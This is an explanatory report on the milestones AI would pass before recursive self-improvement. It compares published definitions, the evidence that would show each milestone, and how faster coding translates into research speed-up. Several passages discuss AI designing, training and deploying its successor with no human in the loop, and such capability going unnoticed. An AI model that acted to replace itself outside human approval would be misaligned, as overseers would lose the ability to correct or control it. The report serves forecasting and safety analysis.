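# Capability milestones before recursive self-improvement in AI

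## What it takes for an AI to build its successor

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. To start this process, an AI would have to take over what companies call AI R&D, which is all the research and engineering that produces a new AI model, from choosing ideas to training and testing. People still direct that work, with growing help from AI. Researchers disagree about how near full automation is, partly because they use one phrase for several things.

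### The idea and its history

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described a self-feeding growth of machine intelligence in 1959. In the route Good (1962) sketched, engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more for a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

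People still quote the version of the argument in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and Yudkowsky (2013) reprints its key paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

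Good's definition requires more ability than his argument needs. A machine that was bad at law and poetry could still start the loop if it were good enough at designing machines. Later definitions keep the loop but don't require the machine to excel at everything else. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic adds that no one has reached this point and that it is not inevitable.

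Even if a machine can design a better one, it does not follow that the next improvement will be as easy to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore counts a gain as recursive only if the successor that a system helps to build is itself better at improving. The successor must either need less work to make the next improvement of similar size or make a bigger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems, so one good successor is not enough. *ReSI* (2026) cites a similar scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which distinguishes between a program that modifies itself, a system that improves within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, where each version is better at optimising the versions after it.

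Much current use of AI in research falls short of that standard. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) can make training cheaper without making the research process behind those gains any more efficient. Recursion begins when the process works on itself. AIDE², a research agent described in *ReSI*, does this on a small scale. Each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the version that the next round edits.

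*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses "self" in "recursive self-improvement" only in a structural sense, to mean that the process of improvement feeds back into itself. The term therefore covers more than a lone program editing its own code, though Yudkowsky's fastest scenario does include a system that rewrites its own software. The feedback can come through better code and designs, through data that one generation produces and the next learns from, or through a finer division of labour among many agents. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, improved through data and reached superhuman play with its design fixed.

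*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats recursive self-improvement more broadly, as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computers and testing procedures. Under this view, a company full of people could already be in the self-improvement loop, which Anthropic's definition rules out. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds observers similarly split. Some see today's AI-assisted research as the early stage of Good's loop, while others see something more mundane. Anthropic's definition is the better end point because a system either meets it or does not, but Burtsev's explains why the period before that point deserves attention.

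### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a team at an AI company wonders whether more code in the training data would make its next model better at mathematics. Getting from that question to a released model takes roughly nine steps, though teams constantly return to earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the same work into over sixty tasks.

| Step | In the example | What it mainly consumes | How easily people can check the result |
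|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Pick this idea over a dozen rivals | Judgment, little time | Hard: its worth shows only after later steps |
| Design an experiment | Fix the data mixes, the model size and the score to compare | Skilled labour | Partly: colleagues catch some flaws |
| Write the code | Prepare the data and the training program | Many hours of labour | Fairly easy, though silent bugs slip through |
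| Run it | Train several small models | Computing power and waiting | Easy for crashes, harder for subtle faults |
| Read the result | Decide whether the difference is real or noise | Skilled labour | Hard without repeat runs |
| Scale up | Repeat with larger models | Much more computing power and waiting | Clear answers, at a high price |
| Train the new model | Combine every accepted change in one large run | Enormous computing power, long waiting | Easy to see progress, hard to know if another recipe would have done better |
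| Evaluate | Test abilities and safety | Labour and computing power | Hard for broad or superhuman ability |
| Release | Put the model to use, inside the company and outside | Labour, decisions, waiting on people | Faults surface late, in use |

Most of the labour is in the early and middle steps. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Epoch AI, which published the interviews, reports that forming hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, but both are crucial. An AI that writes and debugs code therefore saves a large share of the hours without automating the choice of which hypotheses to test.

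The time spent waiting for experiments is harder to reduce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but large experiments require researchers to spread the work over multiple machines and watch for signs of failure. AI can help monitor a training run, but it still has to wait for the run to finish before it can read the result. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the running time of experiments to constrain progress even with abundant AI labour. Teams cannot avoid the expensive steps by experimenting only on small models, because findings do not always hold for larger ones. For example, when Anthropic had agents run a safety research project on their own, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

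Work is easiest to check when someone has fixed the goal in advance. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A timer and those checks are enough to judge the result. No comparable test exists for whether a research question was worth asking. Broadly evaluating a finished model is hard for a related reason, which Genewein and colleagues call the Evaluation Problem. Nobody yet knows how to produce fast, detailed feedback on *general* intelligence that still works once a system exceeds human ability. They argue that without such feedback, a self-improvement loop could stall or degenerate.

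Weak checks matter more in a chain than in a single task, because each step takes the previous one's output as given. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes how, in automated pipelines, a weak idea leads to irrelevant experiments, incorrect code yields misleading results, and unsupported claims end up in a plausible manuscript. In the example, a bug in the data program could make the code-heavy mix look better than it is, and the company would suffer from that mistake again at every larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that people may therefore shift towards verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

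When a new model starts doing research matters more to the self-improvement loop than when it is publicly released, because its gains in ability don't help build the next model until it starts that research.

### Taste, software and autonomy

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Research depends most on research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile questions and experiments and to interpret their results. An ordinary career also progresses from carrying out assigned tasks to deciding what to work on. A new employee is asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates a slow network, and a senior one decides what the team should build next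 quarter. Owen's interviewees in 2024 thought engineering would be easier to automate than idea generation, and two years later Anthropic still reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about goals.

Sources disagree about how much that gap matters. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly describes daily work in the labs as a grinding pursuit of small gains, often with no line between researcher and engineer. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up.

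Small changes still require judgment about which ones to try. Even when AI does the work with little human time, a bad experiment wastes computing power, which companies never have enough of. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought that AI could extract significantly more insight from limited computing power by designing experiments better and choosing better projects. Both depend on research taste, so an AI that works quickly but has poor taste would speed up research while wasting much of that gain on bad experiments.

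Another distinction is between software and hardware progress. AI models improve because chips get better, companies buy more of them, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing power per dollar grows roughly by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3, with some estimates of the last as high as 6. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how well algorithms use it. At these rates, software accounts for a little under half of the growth, measured in doublings.

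AI researchers could improve the software half directly. A better training method is just code, so a company can adopt it once it has been tested. Better chips have to be made in a factory, and Genewein and colleagues expect physical manufacturing to dampen any loop that depends on it. The early milestones therefore concern software, run on whatever hardware a company already has.

Helping researchers is also different from replacing them. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical brilliant human researcher with many automated juniors, who test variations on an idea that the human supplied. This could transform the researcher's output while still relying on a person to start every cycle. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many readers of Anthropic's essay stressed this difference between agents that answer engineers' requests and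 agents that manage the entire endeavour.

One number cannot capture that distance, because it mixes three measures that can move apart:

- **Speed** is how long the work takes compared with skilled people, and how much of it can run at once.
- **Quality** is whether the work is as good as theirs.
- **Autonomy** is how much of the work runs without a person.

An agent may write in an hour what takes an engineer a week, but then need a week of review. A pipeline may run unsupervised for days and produce nothing useful. Burtsev argues that a highly autonomous workflow contributes little to the next model if its outputs fail evaluation, while a process involving many people can pass on most of its gains if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. A claim that AI "does" some share of research is therefore of little use unless it covers speed, autonomy, and contribution to the next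 model.

### Three stages

The path to an AI that builds its own successor has three stages. In the first, **human-speed equivalence**, AI does the work of human AI researchers equally well and in about the same time. In the second, **superhuman speed**, AI does that work many times faster than the best people, with many copies working at once. In the third, **autonomous self-replacement**, an AI system designs, trains, checks and deploys a better successor without human labour.

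Each stage refers to the whole job, so an AI that writes code far faster than humans may still not have reached the first. The gap between the first two could be short. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other uses, whereas training new human researchers takes years. The added researchers would still compete with their own experiments for the same machines.

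If forecasters skip the intermediate milestones and track only whether autonomous self-replacement has arrived, the answer will be "not yet" every year until it happens. They will get no warning and no early sign that a forecast is going wrong. Good's prediction had this defect, because nobody could show it was false until the century ended.

Hyperdimensional expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely out of public view, without a single recognisable event. In Burtsev's model, a self-improvement loop that has just begun to amplify itself can look like ordinary acceleration, and rapid progress can also come from extra money and computers alone. A steep rise in AI ability is therefore not enough to tell which stage the field has reached. Epoch AI proposes tracking more direct measures, such as the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated and how much it helps researchers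 with each task.

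## How the milestones are defined and what would show each one

To tell whether AI has reached one of the three stages, people need a condition that a system either meets or fails. Several groups have published such conditions, but the conditions differ, and none of the groups uses the names human-speed equivalence, superhuman speed or autonomous self-replacement. The choice of definition matters most when the event may be near. Ajeya Cotra notes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

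### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

The most exact conditions come from the forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research step by step. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) begins with the **superhuman coder**, an AI system that does the coding part of AI research, such as turning an idea for an experiment into a working program. To qualify, the system must be efficient enough that a company can use only 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder, and the agents must cover the specialities of the other top coders.

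At a company with 200 researchers, that would mean 6,000 agents. Each agent would take about a day to finish a task that takes the best coder a month. The speed condition applies to finished tasks, so an agent that writes code a thousand times faster than a person but then spends weeks fixing its mistakes would not meet it. The limit on computing power rules out systems that could do the work only by using most of the computers the company needs for experiments.

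A superhuman coder does not have to choose or prioritise experiments. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expect the first such system to have at least the research taste of the median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it. They also set the number of agents at thirty per research engineer, while Kokotajlo and Lifland set it at thirty per researcher. The two companion papers, published in the same month, therefore set different thresholds for a company with many researchers and few engineers.

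A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same conditions of number and speed for the whole job, including research taste. A **superintelligent AI researcher** must also be far better than any person. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the value of a researcher's labour on a logarithmic scale and require the AI's lead over the best researcher to be twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's work must be worth sixteen times the best researcher's. Their last milestone is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task. Like Good's ultraintelligent machine, it is more capable than the self-improvement loop requires.

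### The two wordings of Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, uses a weaker coding milestone called **Automated Coder**. An AI system meets it if a leading company, as it is today, could replace all its human coders with the system and code as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The system may use up to 5% of the company's computing power, and it does not have to be thirty times faster than human coders.

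The AI Futures Project's later *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Both wordings compare AI coding alone with people coding alone, but in different settings. The productivity test fixes the company, its staff and its tasks at a known date. The layoff test applies to whatever company exists when the AI arrives, so a company could pass it partly because its engineers had got worse at coding without AI.

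The layoff wording also makes the milestone sound more final than it is, because a company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI may still badly want both. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI will be speeding up software engineers about twentyfold when it reaches the milestone. If the company is exactly indifferent between the two losses, either one would leave it coding only as fast as its engineers could without AI. On Kokotajlo's estimate, laying off the engineers would then cut coding speed by about 95%, even though an Automated Coder can match what they would do unaided.

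In the comments on the AI Futures Project's spring update, a reader objected that no company actually faces this choice. Imagining both outcomes would not settle a dispute either, because the company would probably fall behind its rivals whichever loss it took. The reader also described a spectrum from layoffs that would be catastrophic, to layoffs that would be a setback, to layoffs that had already happened because the engineers were no longer worth their pay. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weaknesses but replied that all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. Spending is much easier to observe, but a company may spend heavily on AI that can do nothing without an engineer.

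The AI Futures Model also sets a lower bar for the superhuman AI researcher than AI 2027 does. The system must qualify as an Automated Coder, and its research taste must match that of a staff in which everyone was as skilled as the best researcher. It may use only 1% of the company's computing power to match that taste, because companies currently devote less labour to choosing experiments than to coding. The model drops the requirement to be thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. Forecasts for the "superhuman AI researcher" from April 2025 and from 2026 therefore concern different events, and their dates are not directly comparable.

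The model's superintelligent AI researcher has a new definition too, based on how far a person stands from the median in standard deviations (a standard measure of spread). If *s* is that distance, the condition is

*s*(AI) − *s*(best researcher) = 2 × [*s*(best researcher) − *s*(median researcher)].

The median researcher's *s* is zero, so the AI's *s* must be three times the best researcher's. If the best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 7.5 above it, a level that about one researcher in thirty trillion would reach on a normal curve. To make sense of such numbers, the forecasters suggest imagining staff drawn from parallel Earths. A simulation can use this definition, but no company could check whether an AI meets it by comparing the AI with people.

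Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades AI systems by how much they speed up labour. A system is a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster, compared with the AI that was publicly available in January 2023. This assumes the company has had about six months to learn to use the system and can spend as much on running it as on salaries. A level above 3x and 10x AIs requires AI to beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much.

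One advantage of Greenblatt's measure is that a company could test the lower levels with its current staff. But one commenter pointed out that companies now train reasoning models with large amounts of data and feedback from other AIs, and that a staff working at double speed without those AIs might not be able to build the same models. Older AI systems might therefore already count as large accelerators. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees do or would typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. His levels also don't measure autonomy, because a 10x AI could depend on a person for every decision.

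### Taking the people away

Cotra bases her milestones on a thought experiment about how far output would fall if all the people were removed from a field of work. In farming, it would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

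Suppose people and AI together make 100 units of research progress a year at some company, and the people would make 40 on their own. Cotra's milestones then depend on what AI would make alone:

- **Adequacy** means that AI alone makes some progress, even a single unit.
- **Parity** means that AI alone makes more than 40 units, so removing the AI would hurt more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** means that AI alone makes more than 100 units, because people only get in the way.

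Chess AI has passed all three milestones. A person working with a chess program can draw against another program by playing every move their program suggests, but the person contributes nothing. Automated Coder corresponds to the parity milestone, since its test also compares AI alone with people alone, though only for coding.

Cotra had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" more strictly, as the point when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) would slow by less than 25%. In the example, AI alone would have to make more than 75 units, which falls between parity and supremacy. Cotra calls the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary". Under this definition, a company could have "fully automated" its research and still have good reason to employ researchers, because without them it could lose almost a quarter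 of its progress, and with that its lead.

Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy separately to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. Production covers everything physical that goes into making and running AI, including chips, chip factories, the machines inside those factories and power plants. An AI could reach supremacy in research while still depending on people to keep the electricity on. Cotra expects the production milestones to come later because they require mining, electrical engineering and many other physical skills. She argues that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, people would be worse than useless in practically any physical contest with a measurable outcome. The three stages used here, from human-speed equivalence to autonomous self-replacement, assume existing hardware, so they correspond only to her research milestones.

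### How much a person still does

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates each of sixty-odd tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient, such as for looking something up. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person directs. At 3, it does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

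Mint labels the levels AL0 to AL5 in its report on Anthropic's use of the scale to measure its own research. It describes AL5 as allowing no human in the loop, which is slightly stricter than Epoch AI's "little or no". An AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what work the problem required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic reports AL4 for part of its research and AL5 for none of it.

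The scale measures autonomy more directly than the other ladders, but an AI could earn a 5 for a task it does slowly, or no better than a mediocre employee. The ratings also mix ability with permission. A company that requires a person to approve every training run will stay at 4 on that task even if its AI could do the task without approval.

The ratings are also hard to add up. Epoch AI says it would need to know which tasks AI must automate to set off an intelligence explosion, and that list may change along the way. For example, human researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI agents may have no use for them. Epoch AI warns that a list based on human workflows would completely miss any progress AI made in ways unlike human research.

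OpenAI names its milestones after jobs. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an **automated research intern** as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it reached this goal in September 2026. Its next goal, an **automated AI researcher**, is a system that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

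These definitions are easy to understand, but it is hard for a system to fail them because "can carry out" has no success rate attached, and neither definition limits how often a person may step in or how much computing power the system may use. The emphasis of the later goal has also changed. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the goal was a fully automated researcher that could handle entire projects autonomously. People could still supervise such a system by overseeing the whole programme and leaving each project to the AI, but the system would not fit this description if a person had to rescue every project halfway through.

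### The ladders side by side

The table lists the nearest of the three stages for each milestone. Few milestones match a stage exactly. Each stage refers to the whole job and combines speed, quality and autonomy, while most published milestones specify only one or two of these.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Pace it requires | Role left for people | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Well-defined research tasks | None stated | Directing the work | Before human-speed equivalence |
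| AL0 to AL4 | One task at a time | None stated | From everything down to supervision | Before autonomous self-replacement; speed unknown |
| Automated AI researcher | AI research | None stated | Supervision | Roughly human-speed equivalence |
| Automated Coder | Coding | At least that of human coders without AI | Choosing the research | Human-speed equivalence, for coding only |
| Parity in AI research | All AI research | Above that of people without AI | Still useful, but less so than AI | Human-speed equivalence |
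| Superhuman AI researcher, December 2025 version | All AI research | That of a staff of top researchers | None needed | Upper end of human-speed equivalence |
| Superhuman coder | Coding | 30 times the best coder's, with 30 agents per researcher | Choosing the research | Superhuman speed, for coding only |
| Superhuman AI researcher, April 2025 version | All AI research | 30 times the best researcher's, with 30 agents per researcher | None needed | Superhuman speed |
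| Superintelligent AI researcher | All AI research | 30 times in the 2025 version, with far higher quality | None needed | Beyond the threshold for superhuman speed |
| Adequacy in AI research | All AI research | Anything above zero | Still vital: progress collapses without them | Autonomous self-replacement, perhaps very slow |
| Slowdown under 25% | All AI research | Over 75% of the pace with people | Worth up to a quarter of progress | Autonomous self-replacement at a competitive pace |
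| Supremacy in AI research | All AI research | Above the pace with people | None; they slow it down | Autonomous self-replacement at full strength |
| AL5 on every necessary task | All AI research | None stated | Little or none | Autonomous self-replacement |
| Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI production | Chips, factories and power | As for AI research | As for AI research | Beyond all three |

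People who disagree about how close AI is to "automating AI research" may be thinking of different milestones. They could both be right if one means that Automated Coder is near and the other means that supremacy is far off.

### What would show each stage

For most of these milestones, the direct test is too expensive or disruptive for a company to run, so forecasters rely on cheaper signs, each of which can give a false positive.

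| Stage | Direct test | Cheaper proxy | What can look like success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed equivalence | Give the same whole projects to people without AI and to AI without people, with equal time and computing power, and compare the results | How much AI speeds up engineers; time horizon | A top score on research tasks that come with clear instructions and automatic scoring |
| Superhuman speed | Time AI and the best researchers from an open question to a confirmed answer | Useful experiments finished per week with computing power held fixed | Much more code, while experiments and decisions take as long as before |
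| Autonomous self-replacement | Take people out of every decision and see whether the system releases a better successor that can do the same | A small run, sealed off from human help | A long unattended run towards a goal that people set, in a process that people designed |

**Human-speed equivalence.** A fair comparison has to include choosing the research question, because an AI that is only given good questions isn't tested on research taste. The judges should not know which team did which project, and they may have to wait for someone to try the findings on a larger model. This could take months, and the company would have a newer AI by then.

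Time horizon is the best-known proxy for these milestones. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and the research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. Forecasters disagree about what horizon would be enough. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's spring update, Eli Lifland, one of its two forecasters, said that Kokotajlo's median requirement for an Automated Coder was a horizon of one year at 80% success, while his own was 125 years. They disagree about how reliable the AI must be and how to count tasks that many people share. With so little agreement on the threshold, a measured time horizon cannot show that an AI has reached the milestone.

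The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because its forecasters are less uncertain about the value that corresponds to an Automated Coder. But uplift compares engineers with and without AI, while the milestone depends on what AI can do without engineers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The engineers become twenty times faster, which is Kokotajlo's estimate of the uplift at the milestone. But if AI can't do that 5% at all, the work would stop without the engineers. The group's model has a setting for how long this tail of hard tasks might be, but measuring uplift today does not reveal which tasks are in it.

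Benchmarks are more deceptive still. Lifland and Jurkovic worked through what would remain after AI reached the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with automatic scores. They set the bar at a score that beats about 95% of the human attempts, and still expected agents at that level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. To become a superhuman coder, such an agent would have to:

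- complete projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability;
- work in codebases of over 500,000 lines, up from 20,000;
- manage with a vague description of the goal and no ready-made tests;
- handle several projects that depend on one another;
- learn the specialised work of a particular company; and
- do all this thirty times faster, in thirty times as many copies as there are engineers.

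The forecasters disagreed even about how large these gaps are. For working without ready-made feedback, Lifland's median estimate was six months of progress at the 2024 rate and Jurkovic's was three, while two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated about eighteen.

A finished paper can also be mistaken for research ability. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that machines can already automate the individual components of science, and that the central problem is integrating them. A language model that writes a research paper is therefore not necessarily an AI scientist, which King defines as a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its beliefs based on the results.

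A test of **superhuman speed** has to count all the time until someone has confirmed the answer, because AI speeds up some steps much more than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about a hundred times faster. They expect software progress as a whole to speed up only about fivefold, since researchers would still wait for experiments and discuss the results. A company could therefore make coding much faster and still be far from superhuman speed over the whole job.

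OpenAI similarly says that the amount of code its teams write is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress. The number of experiments is more informative, but a company with more chips will run more of them whether or not its AI has improved, so the proxy in the table holds computing power fixed. It also counts only useful experiments, although someone still has to judge which ones are useful. Outsiders can make few of these measurements, and Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

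**Autonomous self-replacement.** In the direct test, which no company is likely to try with its main model, staff would have to stop choosing goals, repairing broken runs and approving the release. The company would then have to wait for a second generation, because one better successor could be luck.

A small-scale test is more realistic. A company could give agents an older model, a fixed amount of computing power and no human help, and see whether they produced a better model, then one better still. Failure would not prove much, since the agents might need more computing power. Success would show that recursive self-improvement can work at a small scale, but not that it would work at full scale.

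Agents that keep working over a long weekend would be much weaker evidence, because people chose the work on Friday and will fix any mistakes on Monday. A run counts only if it lasts long enough for the agents to finish their assigned work, meet unanticipated problems and decide what to do next.

### Is the order fixed?

The three stages may not arrive in numbered order. AI must reach human-speed equivalence before it can replace itself as quickly as a human staff could build the replacement, because it must first do the whole job about as well as that staff. It could replace itself more slowly without reaching human-speed equivalence, and it could reach superhuman speed in one part of the work before either milestone.

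Some of the published sequences hold only by definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that a superhuman coder cannot arrive after a fully superhuman AI researcher, since coding is part of AI research. Forecasters can't infer from this how long the gap between the two milestones will be, or whether there will be one.

They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. They expect a gap because code is easier to check than research, which gives companies better material for training coders. There may be no gap, though, since people have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard for machines. A great engineer and a great scientist may also differ mainly in what they know, in which case an AI that learned to do one job might soon do the other. If there is a gap, AI will write research code thirty times faster than the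 best coder while people still choose the experiments.

A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether AI could speed up development ten or a hundred times before companies could lay off their engineers. For coding, Kokotajlo's figures imply that at least the tenfold speed-up would come first, since he estimates an uplift of about twenty times when AI becomes Automated Coder. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could accelerate AI research substantially before automating it fully. Full automation could therefore come too late to serve as the first warning of faster AI research.

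Human-speed equivalence could also end almost as soon as it begins. When Lifland and Jurkovic examined METR's data in early 2025, AI systems were already about five times faster than people on the test tasks and perhaps five to ten times cheaper. If that advantage lasts, an AI that matches researchers in quality will already be faster than they are. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that going from an AI coder with human cost and speed to one with thirty times human speed and numbers would take six or seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, with ranges from one month to three or four years.

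AI could also do research autonomously before it could do it quickly. Cotra's adequacy milestone requires only that AI make some progress alone, however slowly. She imagines tens of thousands of agents working together, writing huge amounts of horrible code and advancing AI research a little over several years. If they eventually trained and deployed a better model, they would have achieved autonomous self-replacement in the literal sense, long before matching human researchers. Whether the loop then sped up or stalled would depend on whether successive models improved faster than new discoveries became harder.

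AI might become capable of this without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, AI at the threshold of adequacy makes 1 unit of progress where people and AI together make 100. To test for this ability, a company would have to give up 99% of its progress while its rivals kept all of theirs. No company would do that, so the ability could exist for months or years untested. Cotra thinks today's agents would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she admits this is "not entirely obvious", since agents can already run for long periods, direct other agents and leave notes for one another.

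Companies may also hold back autonomous self-replacement after AI becomes capable of it. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher includes human supervision, and a company could keep requiring human approval for safety reasons even if that slowed the work. Its research would then stay at AL4. To learn whether the AI still needed its supervisors, the company would have to record how often they changed its decisions and whether those changes improved the results.

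## How faster work turns into faster progress

Coding a hundred times faster would speed up AI research by less than that, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. Any speed-up may also fade, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easier ones are made. The pace of progress after a milestone therefore depends on how much of the research cycle AI speeds up, and on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

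### Slow steps set the limit

Suppose one research cycle, from an idea to a confirmed result, takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up a share *f* of that time by a factor of *s*. The accelerated work now takes 100 × *f*/*s* hours, while the rest still takes 100 × (1 − *f*). Dividing the old total by the new one gives a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

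If a research cycle takes 100 hours and half of that is coding, AI that makes coding a hundred times faster cuts the coding from 50 hours to half an hour. The cycle drops to 50.5 hours, so research goes about twice as fast. Even instant coding would hardly help more, since the other 50 hours remain. For research to go five times as fast, the cycle has to fall to 20 hours, which hundredfold faster coding achieves only if coding originally took about 81 of the 100 hours.

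| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up | That work 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 81% | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps one after another, but real teams overlap their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe chips that run one team's experiments while another team writes code. If the chips are already in use all the time, faster coding makes the queue longer without allowing any more experiments of the usual size. The company gains only if it uses the faster coding to get more out of each hour of computing power.

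### From a hundredfold to fivefold

AI 2027's estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up research fivefold rests on this kind of gain, so it does not require coding to fill 81% of the cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland list five ways in which abundant coding labour would change research and guess a range for each:

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrate computing power on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
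| Redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catch bugs before a run and stop hopeless runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Run more elaborate experiments that test several things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Lose variety, since copies of one AI share its blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from concentrating computing power. Today, a company that gave its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth of them might make that team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and might work about five times as fast.

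Multiplying the ranges gives a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5 and call "just a guess". The method may overestimate the speed-up. When they applied it to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave 417, which they rejected as implausible in favour of 25. They also cite interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a company with thirty copies of every employee, each working thirty times as fast. The interviewees' direct estimates of the speed-up in AI progress averaged about five, but their guesses for the separate effects multiplied to about fourteen.

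Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a newsletter critique of AI 2027, argues that automating 80% of an engineer's work would speed up progress by much less than fivefold, because progress depends on computing power and data as well as talent. Under Amdahl's law, automating 80% of the work gives a fivefold speed-up only if the automated work takes no time and the 80% is a share of the whole research cycle. Engineers do only part of the work in that cycle, and writing code is only part of what they do.

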